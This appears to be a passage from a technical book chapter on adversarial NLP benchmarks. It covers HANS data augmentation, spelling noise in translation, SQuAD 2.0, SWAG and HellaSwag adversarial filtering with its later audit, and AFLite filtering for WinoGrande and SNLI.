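### Teaching the templates of HANS

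HANS avoids this problem because it has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs. McCoy and colleagues used its 30 templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, none identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%.

After training on such examples, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs, because it can't use word order. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0% for Decomposable Attention and from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN, while BERT and ESIM improved by 0.3 points. The earlier near-total failure of BERT and ESIM on HANS evidently came from their training data, not from an inability to represent the sentences.

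A perfect score could also mean that BERT had memorized 30 templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training five times, leaving out a different six templates each time, and tested each model on those six. The next table shows some of BERT's results in percent.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | MultiNLI only | With HANS-like pairs, this template left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
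| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | Not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. | The lawyers advised the manager. | Entailed | 100 | 96 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Not entailed | 0 | 0 |
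| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Entailed | 100 | 3 |

BERT handled "probably" and "certainly" well, even though both templates were left out of training in the same run. It apparently combined what it had already learned about these words with the new pattern that a clause in the premise isn't always true. It also went from getting every example with subject and object swapped wrong to getting them all right.

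Training on passives backfired when all of them had the same label. In one run, none of the passives in the training data entailed their hypothesis, and BERT then rejected every passive that did, though it had accepted all of them before the extra training. In another run, all the passives in the training data entailed their hypothesis, and BERT accepted every passive that it should have rejected. In both runs, the added data had made the passive an artifact that gave away the label, much as deleting too many questions reversed what the cue word predicted in the invented example.

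When BERT was tested on templates left out of its training, its average accuracy on the 15 non-entailed templates was 56%, compared with 12% after training on MultiNLI alone. But its average on the entailed templates fell from 97% to 73%, so some of the improvement came from predicting non-entailment more often in general. Accuracy over all 30 templates rose from 55% to 64%, whereas training on every template had raised it to 100%.

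McCoy and colleagues also used a test by Dasgupta and colleagues, which has a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. Its pairs are comparisons. For example, the premise says that one animal is not nastier than another, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. Training with HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed examples from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. BERT still labeled all the entailed examples correctly, so it hadn't improved simply by rejecting more hypotheses overall. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the short examples benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

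*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which adding one kind of example to the training data improved accuracy on that kind but not on others.

### Which spelling errors a translation model learns to handle

Experiments on machine translation give a clearer picture of this limit, because researchers can train and test a model on every combination of several kinds of noise. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, used a model that builds its representation of each word from the letters. They trained copies of it on text with different kinds of misspelling:

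- Scrambled words have all their letters in random order.
- Keyboard typos replace one letter per word with a neighboring key.
- Human errors come from collections of real mistakes, such as corrections in the edit history of French Wikipedia.

The table gives results for French-to-English translation. The scores are BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference translation. Higher scores are better.

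| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mix of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each copy learned to handle the errors in its own training text but barely improved on the others. The copy trained on keyboard typos, for example, was no better at human errors than the copy trained on clean text. The copy trained on the mix did well on all three kinds but lost more than five points on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk contrast this with people, who can read scrambled words without practice.

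Training did carry over from more severe to milder scrambling. The copy trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.5 on words with only two neighboring letters swapped, but a copy trained on such swaps scored 2.7 on fully scrambled words. The model's internal weights suggest that training on scrambled words made it largely ignore letter order, since it gave nearly equal weight to every letter position. Ignoring order works for any rearrangement of letters, but it doesn't help when a letter is wrong or missing.

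Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 German examples of human errors and found that 34% came from the way words sound and 32% were missing letters. None of their artificial noise imitated either kind. The models trained on human errors may also have benefited from seeing some of the test misspellings during training, because the researchers took both sets of errors from the same lists.

Training on better artificial noise can help a model handle some human errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) trained models on a mix of artificial errors, including inserted letters. The models regained between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points they had lost to human errors. The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a translation test made from Reddit comments.

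These results also make the spelling test in the inoculation study look less conclusive. Belinkov and Bisk altered the entire training set (235,000 sentences for French), while Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples. The tasks and models differ, but a model that takes letters as input can learn to handle keyboard typos if it is trained on enough of them.

### Questions written by people

Programs generated most of the hard examples in these experiments, and models easily learn the regular patterns in a program's output. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared programs with human writers when they introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD. A model must recognize when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer and decline to give one.

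Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable. Each had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and, later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a careless reader might give the name of the act.

For comparison, the researchers also generated unanswerable questions automatically in two ways. One method paired a question with a similarly worded paragraph from the same article, and the other used AddSent's rules to replace names, numbers, nouns and adjectives in an answerable question. They trained three models separately on each kind of data and tested them on the same kind. To keep the comparison fair, they generated training questions only for the 285 training articles that also had human-written ones. Each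 test set used the articles and answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0's development set, plus about as many unanswerable questions of the relevant kind. The table gives F1 scores over both answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model | Other paragraph | AddSent's rules | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

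The best model scored 22 points lower on the human-written questions than on the rule-made ones, even though each time it had trained on the same kind of questions it was tested on. People scored 89.0 on the human-written set, so bad questions can't explain most of the difference. Rajpurkar and colleagues did find that 7 of the 100 supposedly unanswerable questions they checked had an answer, which would lower the scores a little.

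The same check suggests why the human-written questions were harder to learn. Only 41% of them used an antonym or changed a name, number or date, as AddSent's rules do. Others added a negation, set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met, or asked about something the paragraph left open. When models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer the crowdworker had in mind.

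By November 2019, Yang and colleagues had listed a system based on XLNet that scored 90.1 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, above the human score of 89.5. The training questions had not changed since 2018, so the improvement came from better models and pretraining.

When a fixed program generated the adversarial examples, training on examples of the same kind corrected most failures, provided that the model could represent the relevant difference and had enough examples. Models also improved on changed tests mainly when the training data had varied the feature that changed, as AddSentDiverse did with the distractor's position. On the human-written questions, the best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested still scored more than 20 points below people after training on tens of thousands of such questions.

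## SWAG and HellaSwag: filtering the wrong answers

SQuAD 2.0 stayed hard for models even after they trained on it, because people wrote its unanswerable questions with more variety than AddSent's rules could produce. Zellers and colleagues wanted SWAG to stay hard too, but they had a language model write the wrong answers instead of people. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

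Each SWAG question gives one caption from a YouTube clip or film and the first words of the next caption. A model must choose which of four endings describes what happens next. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending, which comes from the real caption, is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". One wrong ending is that she "smiles with someone as the music plays".

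### Leaving out one example at a time

Zellers and colleagues measure how hard a dataset D is for a type of model f with this formula:

I(D, f) = (1 / N) · Σ L(f(θᵢ*), (xᵢ, yᵢ)), for i = 1, …, N

θᵢ* = argmin L(f(θ), D without (xᵢ, yᵢ))

N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the input of example i, and yᵢ is its correct label. θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. "Argmin" means the value of θ that minimizes the loss, so θᵢ* is the parameters the model learns from every example except i. I is the average loss on an example when the model has trained on all the others. D is adversarial for f if I is likely to be high.

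For the invented collection of 100 questions, suppose that f can learn only to pick the choice with the cue word or to avoid it, whichever works better on its training questions, and that L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On the full collection, f always learns to pick the word and gets only the 20 exceptions wrong, so I = 0.2. On the 20 exceptions alone, f learns to avoid the word and gets every question right, so I = 0.

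On the balanced set of 40, I = 1. Holding out a question whose right choice contains the cue word leaves 19 questions of that kind and 20 of the other, so f learns to avoid the word and gets the held-out question wrong. The same happens in reverse for the other 20 questions. Holding out a larger random part of the 40 would bring the average loss closer to 0.5, the result of guessing.

Because I depends on f, a dataset that is adversarial for one model may be easy for another. The formula also doesn't account for human performance, so a dataset with random labels would be adversarial for every model. The designers therefore need human readers to confirm that the questions have correct answers.

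### From 1,023 endings to three

Zellers and colleagues could not maximize I directly. Swapping one whole ending for another is an all-or-nothing change, and the usual training methods work by making many small adjustments. Their adversarial filtering procedure instead improves the choice of endings over many rounds:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each context, and the program assigns nine of them as the current wrong answers.
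2. The program splits the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains an adversary model on the training part to tell real endings from the assigned wrong ones. The adversary model is the model whose errors decide which endings stay.
4. For each context in the test part, it finds wrong endings that the adversary model scores below the real one. It replaces two of them with unused endings that get higher scores.
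5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random splits until the adversary model's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the adversary model gives the real ending a score of 0.6 and one of the nine wrong endings 0.2. The program can replace that wrong ending with an unused one that scores 0.7, which the model would choose over the real ending. Each round splits the data differently, so every context is eventually in the test part, and the dataset becomes hard no matter how people later split it.

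The language model was trained on the same kinds of captions. To keep it from repeating real endings from its training, the researchers trained five copies, each on a different four fifths of the data, and used each copy to write endings only for the remaining fifth.

SWAG's adversary model combined four small models that relied mainly on style. One used the lengths of the texts and their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Another averaged the vectors of the words, a third used short word sequences, and the fourth took the words in order, with all but the 100 most common replaced by their parts of speech. Style should not predict what happens next in a video, so Zellers and colleagues considered any success by these models a sign of annotation artifacts. Filtering lowered the combined accuracy from about 60% to near chance, which filtering against the length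 and perplexity model alone did not achieve.

An ending that fools the adversary model may be a good ending, so crowdworkers saw each context with its real ending and five of the nine machine-written endings left after filtering. They rated every ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish and picked the best two. The real ending was among the best two 73.7% of the time, and the researchers dropped the question when it was not. They also removed machine-written endings that a worker had rated as gibberish or picked as the best, and kept three wrong endings per question.

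The bag-of-words classifier fastText scored 67% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone but 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. The best model Zellers and colleagues tested was ESIM with ELMo, pretrained word representations that depend on the surrounding words. This model scored 59.2%, while the majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 88%.

A model with ELMo that was given the four endings without the context scored about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained because their adversary models were purely stylistic, and they suggested repeating the filtering later with better models.

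### BERT reaches the human level

SWAG appeared in August 2018. Two months later, *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, reported 86.3% for BERT-Large on SWAG's test set and 78.0% for the original GPT. The human scores were 88% for five crowdworkers and 85% for one expert, both measured on only 100 questions. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so as far as anyone could tell, BERT was already as good as people.

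In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT had managed this by training and testing BERT-Large on versions of SWAG with some information missing. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7 |
| Endings only | 74.8 |
| Endings only, with the words of each ending shuffled | 60.4 |

BERT still did slightly better without the context or the word order than ESIM with ELMo had done with both. When the researchers shuffled the words in the endings but kept the context, BERT's score fell by less than 10 points. They concluded that BERT had mainly learned to recognize the style of machine-written text.

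Some wrong endings are absurd in any context, so style is probably not the whole explanation. In one SWAG question, a man who has just poured egg batter into a pan "stirs the dough into a kite". A reader who sees only the words "dough" and "kite", in any order, can guess that this ending is wrong. The guess takes some knowledge of the world, but it doesn't require working out what follows from the context, which is the ability SWAG was supposed to test.

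BERT also learned the task quickly. With 64 training examples, it scored higher than ESIM with ELMo trained on the full set, although it needed at least 16,000 to approach the human score.

Zellers and colleagues then tested whether a stronger adversary model could have kept SWAG difficult. They repeated the filtering on the YouTube captions with BERT-Large as the adversary model. BERT's accuracy stopped falling at about 75% when the endings came from SWAG's original language model, but dropped below 30% when they came from GPT. Filtering can only choose among the endings that the generator produces, so it does not help if BERT can distinguish nearly all of them from human writing.

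### Better generators and longer texts

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the adversary model. They kept the YouTube captions, dropped the film captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on a wide range of subjects.

Longer endings are easier for both people and BERT to judge because they give GPT more chances to make a mistake. On WikiHow, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. The researchers chose two-sentence endings. Before any human checks, people scored 93.5% on these questions and BERT scored 41.1%.

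The endings from the YouTube captions were only about a third as long. BERT scored 25.5% on them, no better than guessing, but people scored only 60%. On short texts, many of the endings that fooled BERT evidently fooled people too. Zellers and colleagues call the range between these problems a "Goldilocks" zone, where people find the text ridiculous but models cannot tell it from human writing.

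The researchers used several rounds of human checks to bring the captions into this range. In each round, a worker saw the real ending and five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced any of the five that looked realistic. Finally, they kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers agreed most. People then scored 94.0% on the caption questions in the test set.

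The next table compares test accuracy in percent on the two datasets. Each model was trained on the training questions from the dataset it was tested on.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| People, majority of five | 88.0 | 95.6 |

BERT-Large scored highest among the models even though the filtering had targeted it. When it was wrong, it often chose an ending that matched the topic of the context. After a passage about blaming technology for unfinished homework, for example, it chose an incoherent ending about a plane, a traffic report and a laptop. Half of the test questions came from activity and how-to categories that were absent from the training set. BERT scored 45.0% on these and 49.7% on the others, so unfamiliar subjects explain little of its failure.

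The 48-point gap between BERT and people is partly a product of selection. The researchers chose endings because BERT got them wrong and questions because people got them right. The gap shows that they could find tens of thousands of questions that people answered easily and that BERT could not learn to answer from matching training data, but it does not measure how much worse BERT was at predicting everyday events in general.

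### From one dataset to the other

After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points lower than after training on HellaSwag itself. It scored 28% on the WikiHow questions, which use a kind of text that SWAG does not contain. If BERT had learned to predict events from SWAG, that ability should have carried over to HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense.

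The low score is weaker evidence than it looks. HellaSwag's wrong endings were selected because BERT-Large often failed to reject them, even after training on similar ones, so a copy trained only on SWAG was bound to do poorly.

Training on HellaSwag instead of SWAG lowered BERT's SWAG score by 15 points. It still scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, which HellaSwag lacks. BERT must have learned something that applies to endings from both generators. This could be knowledge of which events are plausible or of features common to machine-written text, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

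### A model stronger than the filter

Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how hard HellaSwag would be for future models. They made several versions of the WikiHow questions without human checks, each with a different adversary model, and tested BERT-Large on all of them. Filtering with SWAG's stylistic models barely made the questions harder for BERT-Large. BERT-Large scored 63% when the adversary model was BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters.

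The HellaSwag paper concluded that a model stronger than the adversary would do better but would not solve the task. But BERT-Large scored about 41% on WikiHow questions filtered against BERT-Large itself, and roughly 20 points higher when the adversary had only a third as many parameters. Nothing in the experiment suggested that the gains would stop with the next model.

The researchers then forecast how much pretraining a model would need to match human accuracy. They estimated how many hours each existing model's pretraining would have taken on one RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card at the time, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of that number. Extending the line to the human score gave a billion GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single card, assuming no improvements in algorithms or hardware.

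Later progress was much faster. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Most scores come from the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues maintained until November 2024, and the October 2022 score comes from *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3 |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2 |
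| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6 |
| October 2022 | Three models combined, Zhang and colleagues | 95.9 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, with ten solved examples in its prompt | 95.3 |
| | People | 95.6 |

RoBERTa closed more than three quarters of the gap between BERT-Large and people in just over two months. Progress then slowed until at least March 2020, but by October 2022 models had reached the human level, and one from Zhang and colleagues scored 0.3 points above it. That lead is too small to show that the model was better than people, because Zellers and colleagues estimated the human score from 400 questions, which gives it a standard error of about one point.

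Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer than a billion GPU-hours. Using that many between May 2019 and October 2022 would have required more than 33,000 RTX 2080 Ti cards running continuously. The group's models were versions of DeBERTa with 567 million parameters, less than twice BERT-Large's 340 million, and they trained them on eight GPUs, starting from a published copy of DeBERTa.

The models had also trained on many other datasets, but this accounts for little of the result. A single DeBERTa trained on HellaSwag alone scored 95.1% on the validation set, and the best version with additional datasets scored 96.1%. Most of the improvement over BERT therefore came from better pretraining.

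The forecast assumed no algorithmic improvements, so these results do not strictly contradict it, but they show that it was useless as a guide to how long HellaSwag would remain hard. The researchers fitted a line to models that all scored below 50% and extended it to 95.6%, as though training methods would stay the same.

GPT-4 reached its score without training on the full set of HellaSwag questions. It scored 98.0% on the WikiHow part, compared with 96.5% for people, but 90.1% on the YouTube captions, compared with 94.0% for people. The correct WikiHow endings are real sentences from a public website, and GPT-4 may have read many of them in pretraining. This could have raised its WikiHow score even though Zellers and colleagues never released the test labels.

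### The 2025 audit

A high score on HellaSwag may also be weaker evidence of common sense than its designers intended. For *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 validation questions. They gave Claude the intended answers. It first checked for errors of grammar and sense, then judged whether other endings were just as good. The table gives the percentage of questions with each problem.

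| Problem | YouTube captions | WikiHow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 95.7 | 12.9 | 39.7 |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong ending | 43.5 | 37.5 | 39.4 |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 71.1 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Another ending as good as the correct one | 31.3 | 16.3 | 21.1 |
| No sensible ending at all | 10.0 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

Claude found problems of grammar or sense in all but 4.9% of the questions. GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so Chizhov and colleagues are mistaken to blame it for the ungrammatical contexts. People wrote the contexts as video captions, and many are clumsy. In one, a man "takes an knife and explains how to sharpen it".

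The 21.1% figure for questions with several good answers is probably too high. If two endings are equally good, people should choose the official one only about half the time. With such a tie in 21% of the questions, they would lose about 10 points and score at most 90%, but they scored 95.6%. On the captions, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 84%, but people scored 94.0%. Claude may have counted endings as equally good when people still slightly preferred the real one.

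The nonsensical endings are a more serious problem, and they result from the dataset's design. Zellers and colleagues wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous but BERT would not recognize as nonsense. Once models can recognize nonsense, they can often eliminate the wrong endings without considering the context.

Chizhov and colleagues tested this by removing the context and keeping only the endings. When an ending began mid-sentence, they also kept the first words of that sentence. They tested ten language models without further training, and counted as each model's answer the ending whose words had the highest average probability. The next table shows four of the models. Its percentages are sums of rounded numbers, so they may be off by a point.

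| Model | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 46 | 37 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 84 | 62 | 71 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87 | 65 | 74 |

Models made the same choice with and without the context 68% of the time, averaged over all the tests. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that memorized answers are the main reason, because models often repeated their wrong choices too. Replacing the context with a meaningless Latin placeholder gave similar results.

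An unchanged choice does not prove that a model did not use the context, since a sensible ending can be the best one both with and without it. The context also raised the accuracy of the two largest models by about 22 points. Agreement also depended on the method. When the researchers showed OLMo all four endings and asked for the number of the best one, it made the same choice with and without the context only 50% of the time. Still, a model that gets 65% of the questions right without the context can get much of its score without the reasoning that HellaSwag was meant to test.

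Length gives away some answers too. Llama 3.2 scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

Chizhov and colleagues used these findings to select a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with any problem listed in the first table except a nonsensical wrong ending, questions whose endings differed too much in length, and questions that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 questions, 15.2% of the original validation set, and 98.2% of them came from WikiHow.

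Smaller models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but larger ones scored higher, so cleaning the dataset did not make it hard again for strong models. Without the context, the smaller models scored below 25%, worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen the questions partly by removing those that these same models got right without context, so a low score was expected, but a score below chance suggests that they removed too many. As in the invented collection after all 80 cue-following questions were deleted, whatever had made an ending look right on its own now pointed more often to a wrong one.

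### Why another round is harder

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually, so they proposed building another dataset in the same format with the best generator and adversary model then available, and repeating this as models improved. HellaSwag had shown that this could work once. BERT really did fail, scoring 47.3% despite matching training data, but that result depended on BERT's abilities and on the endings GPT had written. In terms of the formula, *D* had stayed the same while *f* had changed, and *I* had fallen from more than half the questions to about one in twenty.

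Another round needs a generator whose mistakes people notice and the best models miss. This can fail, as it did with the short YouTube captions, where filtering reduced BERT to chance accuracy but left people at 60%. A better generator writes fewer obviously wrong endings, and a better adversary model detects more of those that remain. The endings that survive are then more likely to be reasonable, and a question with several reasonable endings has no single correct answer.

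## AFLite: removing the predictable examples

SWAG and HellaSwag needed a language model to write wrong answers, but designers can also filter a dataset without generating answers, by deleting the questions that models predict too easily. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), in *WinoGrande*. They wanted a larger and harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. A twin question replaces "large" with "small", which reverses the answer.

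For WinoGrande, crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions in twin pairs, and 53,000 of them passed a check by other workers. The researchers used 6,000 to prepare the filter and ran AFLite on the rest. AFLite kept 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. The researchers then put about 31,700 of the deleted questions back into the training set, for a total of 40,938 training questions and 43,972 in the whole dataset. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set, where random guessing would score 50%, and the majority vote of three crowdworkers scored 94.0%.

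More than three quarters of the usual training set therefore consists of questions that AFLite deleted, while the test set has none, so the 79.1% score does not come from training on data filtered like the test set. When the researchers trained RoBERTa and BERT on the 9,248 filtered questions alone, both scored at chance.

### Scoring how predictable an example is

SWAG's program retrained its adversary model in every round. AFLite uses the large model only once, to turn each example into a fixed list of numbers, called a representation. It then repeatedly trains linear classifiers, which only weight these numbers and add them up, so training them takes little compute. AFLite also adds no text, so it cannot introduce the machine-written style that BERT detected in SWAG.

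Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied the theory. Let S be a set of examples, Φ the representation and M a family of classifiers. The representation bias is the accuracy that such classifiers reach on examples they have not trained on, using only Φ:

R(Φ, S, M) = average over T of [accuracy on T of a classifier trained on S without T]

T is a random part of S with a fixed size. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least n examples with the lowest R. Nobody can compute this for a real dataset, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of examples. But R can be split into one number per example, the predictability score:

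p(i) = share of correct answers on example i among classifiers trained without i

R(Φ, S, M) = (1 / |S|) · Σ p(i), for all i in S

If T always contains one example and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then R equals 1 − I for the same classifier, where I is SWAG's measure of difficulty.

AFLite approximates the ideal filter by deleting the highest scores first:

1. Train a large model on a small part of the data, use it to compute a representation of every other example, and discard that part.
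2. Divide the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part and let it label the other. Repeat this many times with new divisions.
3. Compute each example's predictability score from the labels it received while held out.
4. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below a threshold τ.
5. Return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reached the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

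For WinoGrande, each round used 64 classifiers trained on 10,000 questions each, with k = 500 and τ = 0.75.

Suppose k = 2, τ = 0.75, and a dataset has five items, each of which received ten predictions while held out.

| Item | Correct in round 1 | Score | Result | Correct in round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Deleted | – | – |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | Deleted | – | – |
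| C | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | Kept | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| D | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | Kept | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| E | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | Kept | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

The average score in round 1 is 0.72, which estimates R. Item C also reaches the threshold, but AFLite may delete only two items per round. In round 2, the classifiers train without A and B. If they followed the same pattern as C, the pattern is now harder to learn, and C's score drops to 0.7. No item reaches 0.75, so the filter stops with an average score of about 0.57. Deleting every item that reached the threshold in round 1 would have removed C unnecessarily.

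The classifiers usually got item E wrong, perhaps because it requires careful reading or because its label is wrong. AFLite keeps it in either case.

Repeated rounds also make a difference on real data. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted SNLI's most predictable examples in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left. After the full procedure, which left the same number of examples, it scored 62.6%.

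### SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI three times, once each with representations from ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last three columns, the models were both trained and tested on filtered data.

| | All of SNLI | Random training set | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
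| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 86.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

RoBERTa lost 30 points on the data filtered with its own representation. With a random training set of equal size, it lost only 4.3 points, so having fewer examples explains little of the drop. On data filtered with the much weaker ESIM, RoBERTa still lost 13.7 points.

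The hypothesis-only score fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which means many of SNLI's artifacts were gone. Some may remain, since the score is still above the 33% that guessing would give if the three labels were equally common. But the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions, so a model can gain a few points just by favoring the most common label.

RoBERTa's accuracy also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Le Bras and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random training set for these two datasets, but having less training data probably had little effect on accuracy. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on a random third of each dataset, and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on MultiNLI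 and 1.0 on QNLI.

Human accuracy on SNLI fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues calculated this accuracy from the five labels that SNLI's validation examples already had, so the drop means the original annotators disagreed more often about the examples AFLite kept.

### Filtered training data and adversarial test sets

Researchers can also train a model on a filtered dataset and then test it on adversarial test sets that weren't used in the filtering, such as HANS and the stress tests. If AFLite removes the patterns that mislead models, training on the remaining examples should raise scores on these tests.

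In this experiment, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa separately on the 182,000 SNLI examples they kept after filtering, on a random 182,000, and on all of SNLI. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five seeds, with the standard deviation. The HANS rows cover only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. NLI Diagnostics is a set of handwritten examples sorted by the kind of reasoning they require.

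| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| NLI Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 68.4 ± 3.0 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
| Stress tests, spelling errors | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

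Training on the filtered data raised all three HANS scores, although it had only a third as many examples. The 18-point gain on subsequence pairs is about six times its standard error. The 17-point gain on constituent pairs is much less certain, with a standard error of about 7.5 points, because results varied widely between seeds. RoBERTa still got most subsequence and constituent pairs wrong after filtering.

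Filtering made little difference on the other tests. The two stress-test changes in the table are within the variation between seeds, as is a drop from 73.5% to 72.0% on the stress tests that add distracting phrases. The random examples did best on the knowledge questions. Scores on the Diagnostics questions about logic and word meaning rose by less than a point, but accuracy on those about who did what to whom fell from 72.6% to 69.9%, a drop of nearly four times the standard error.

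That last result is odd, since many HANS pairs also depend on who did what to whom. The filtered training set has a surplus of neutral examples, which may have taught RoBERTa to answer "neutral" more often. On HANS, that answer counts as a correct rejection. Accuracy on entailed pairs would show whether this happened, but Le Bras and colleagues do not report it.

They also trained RoBERTa further on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models. Starting from filtered SNLI instead of all of SNLI raised accuracy by 6.6 points in the first round, from 58.5% to 65.1%, but by only 0.8 and 2.7 points in the other two. They ran this experiment with only one seed, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

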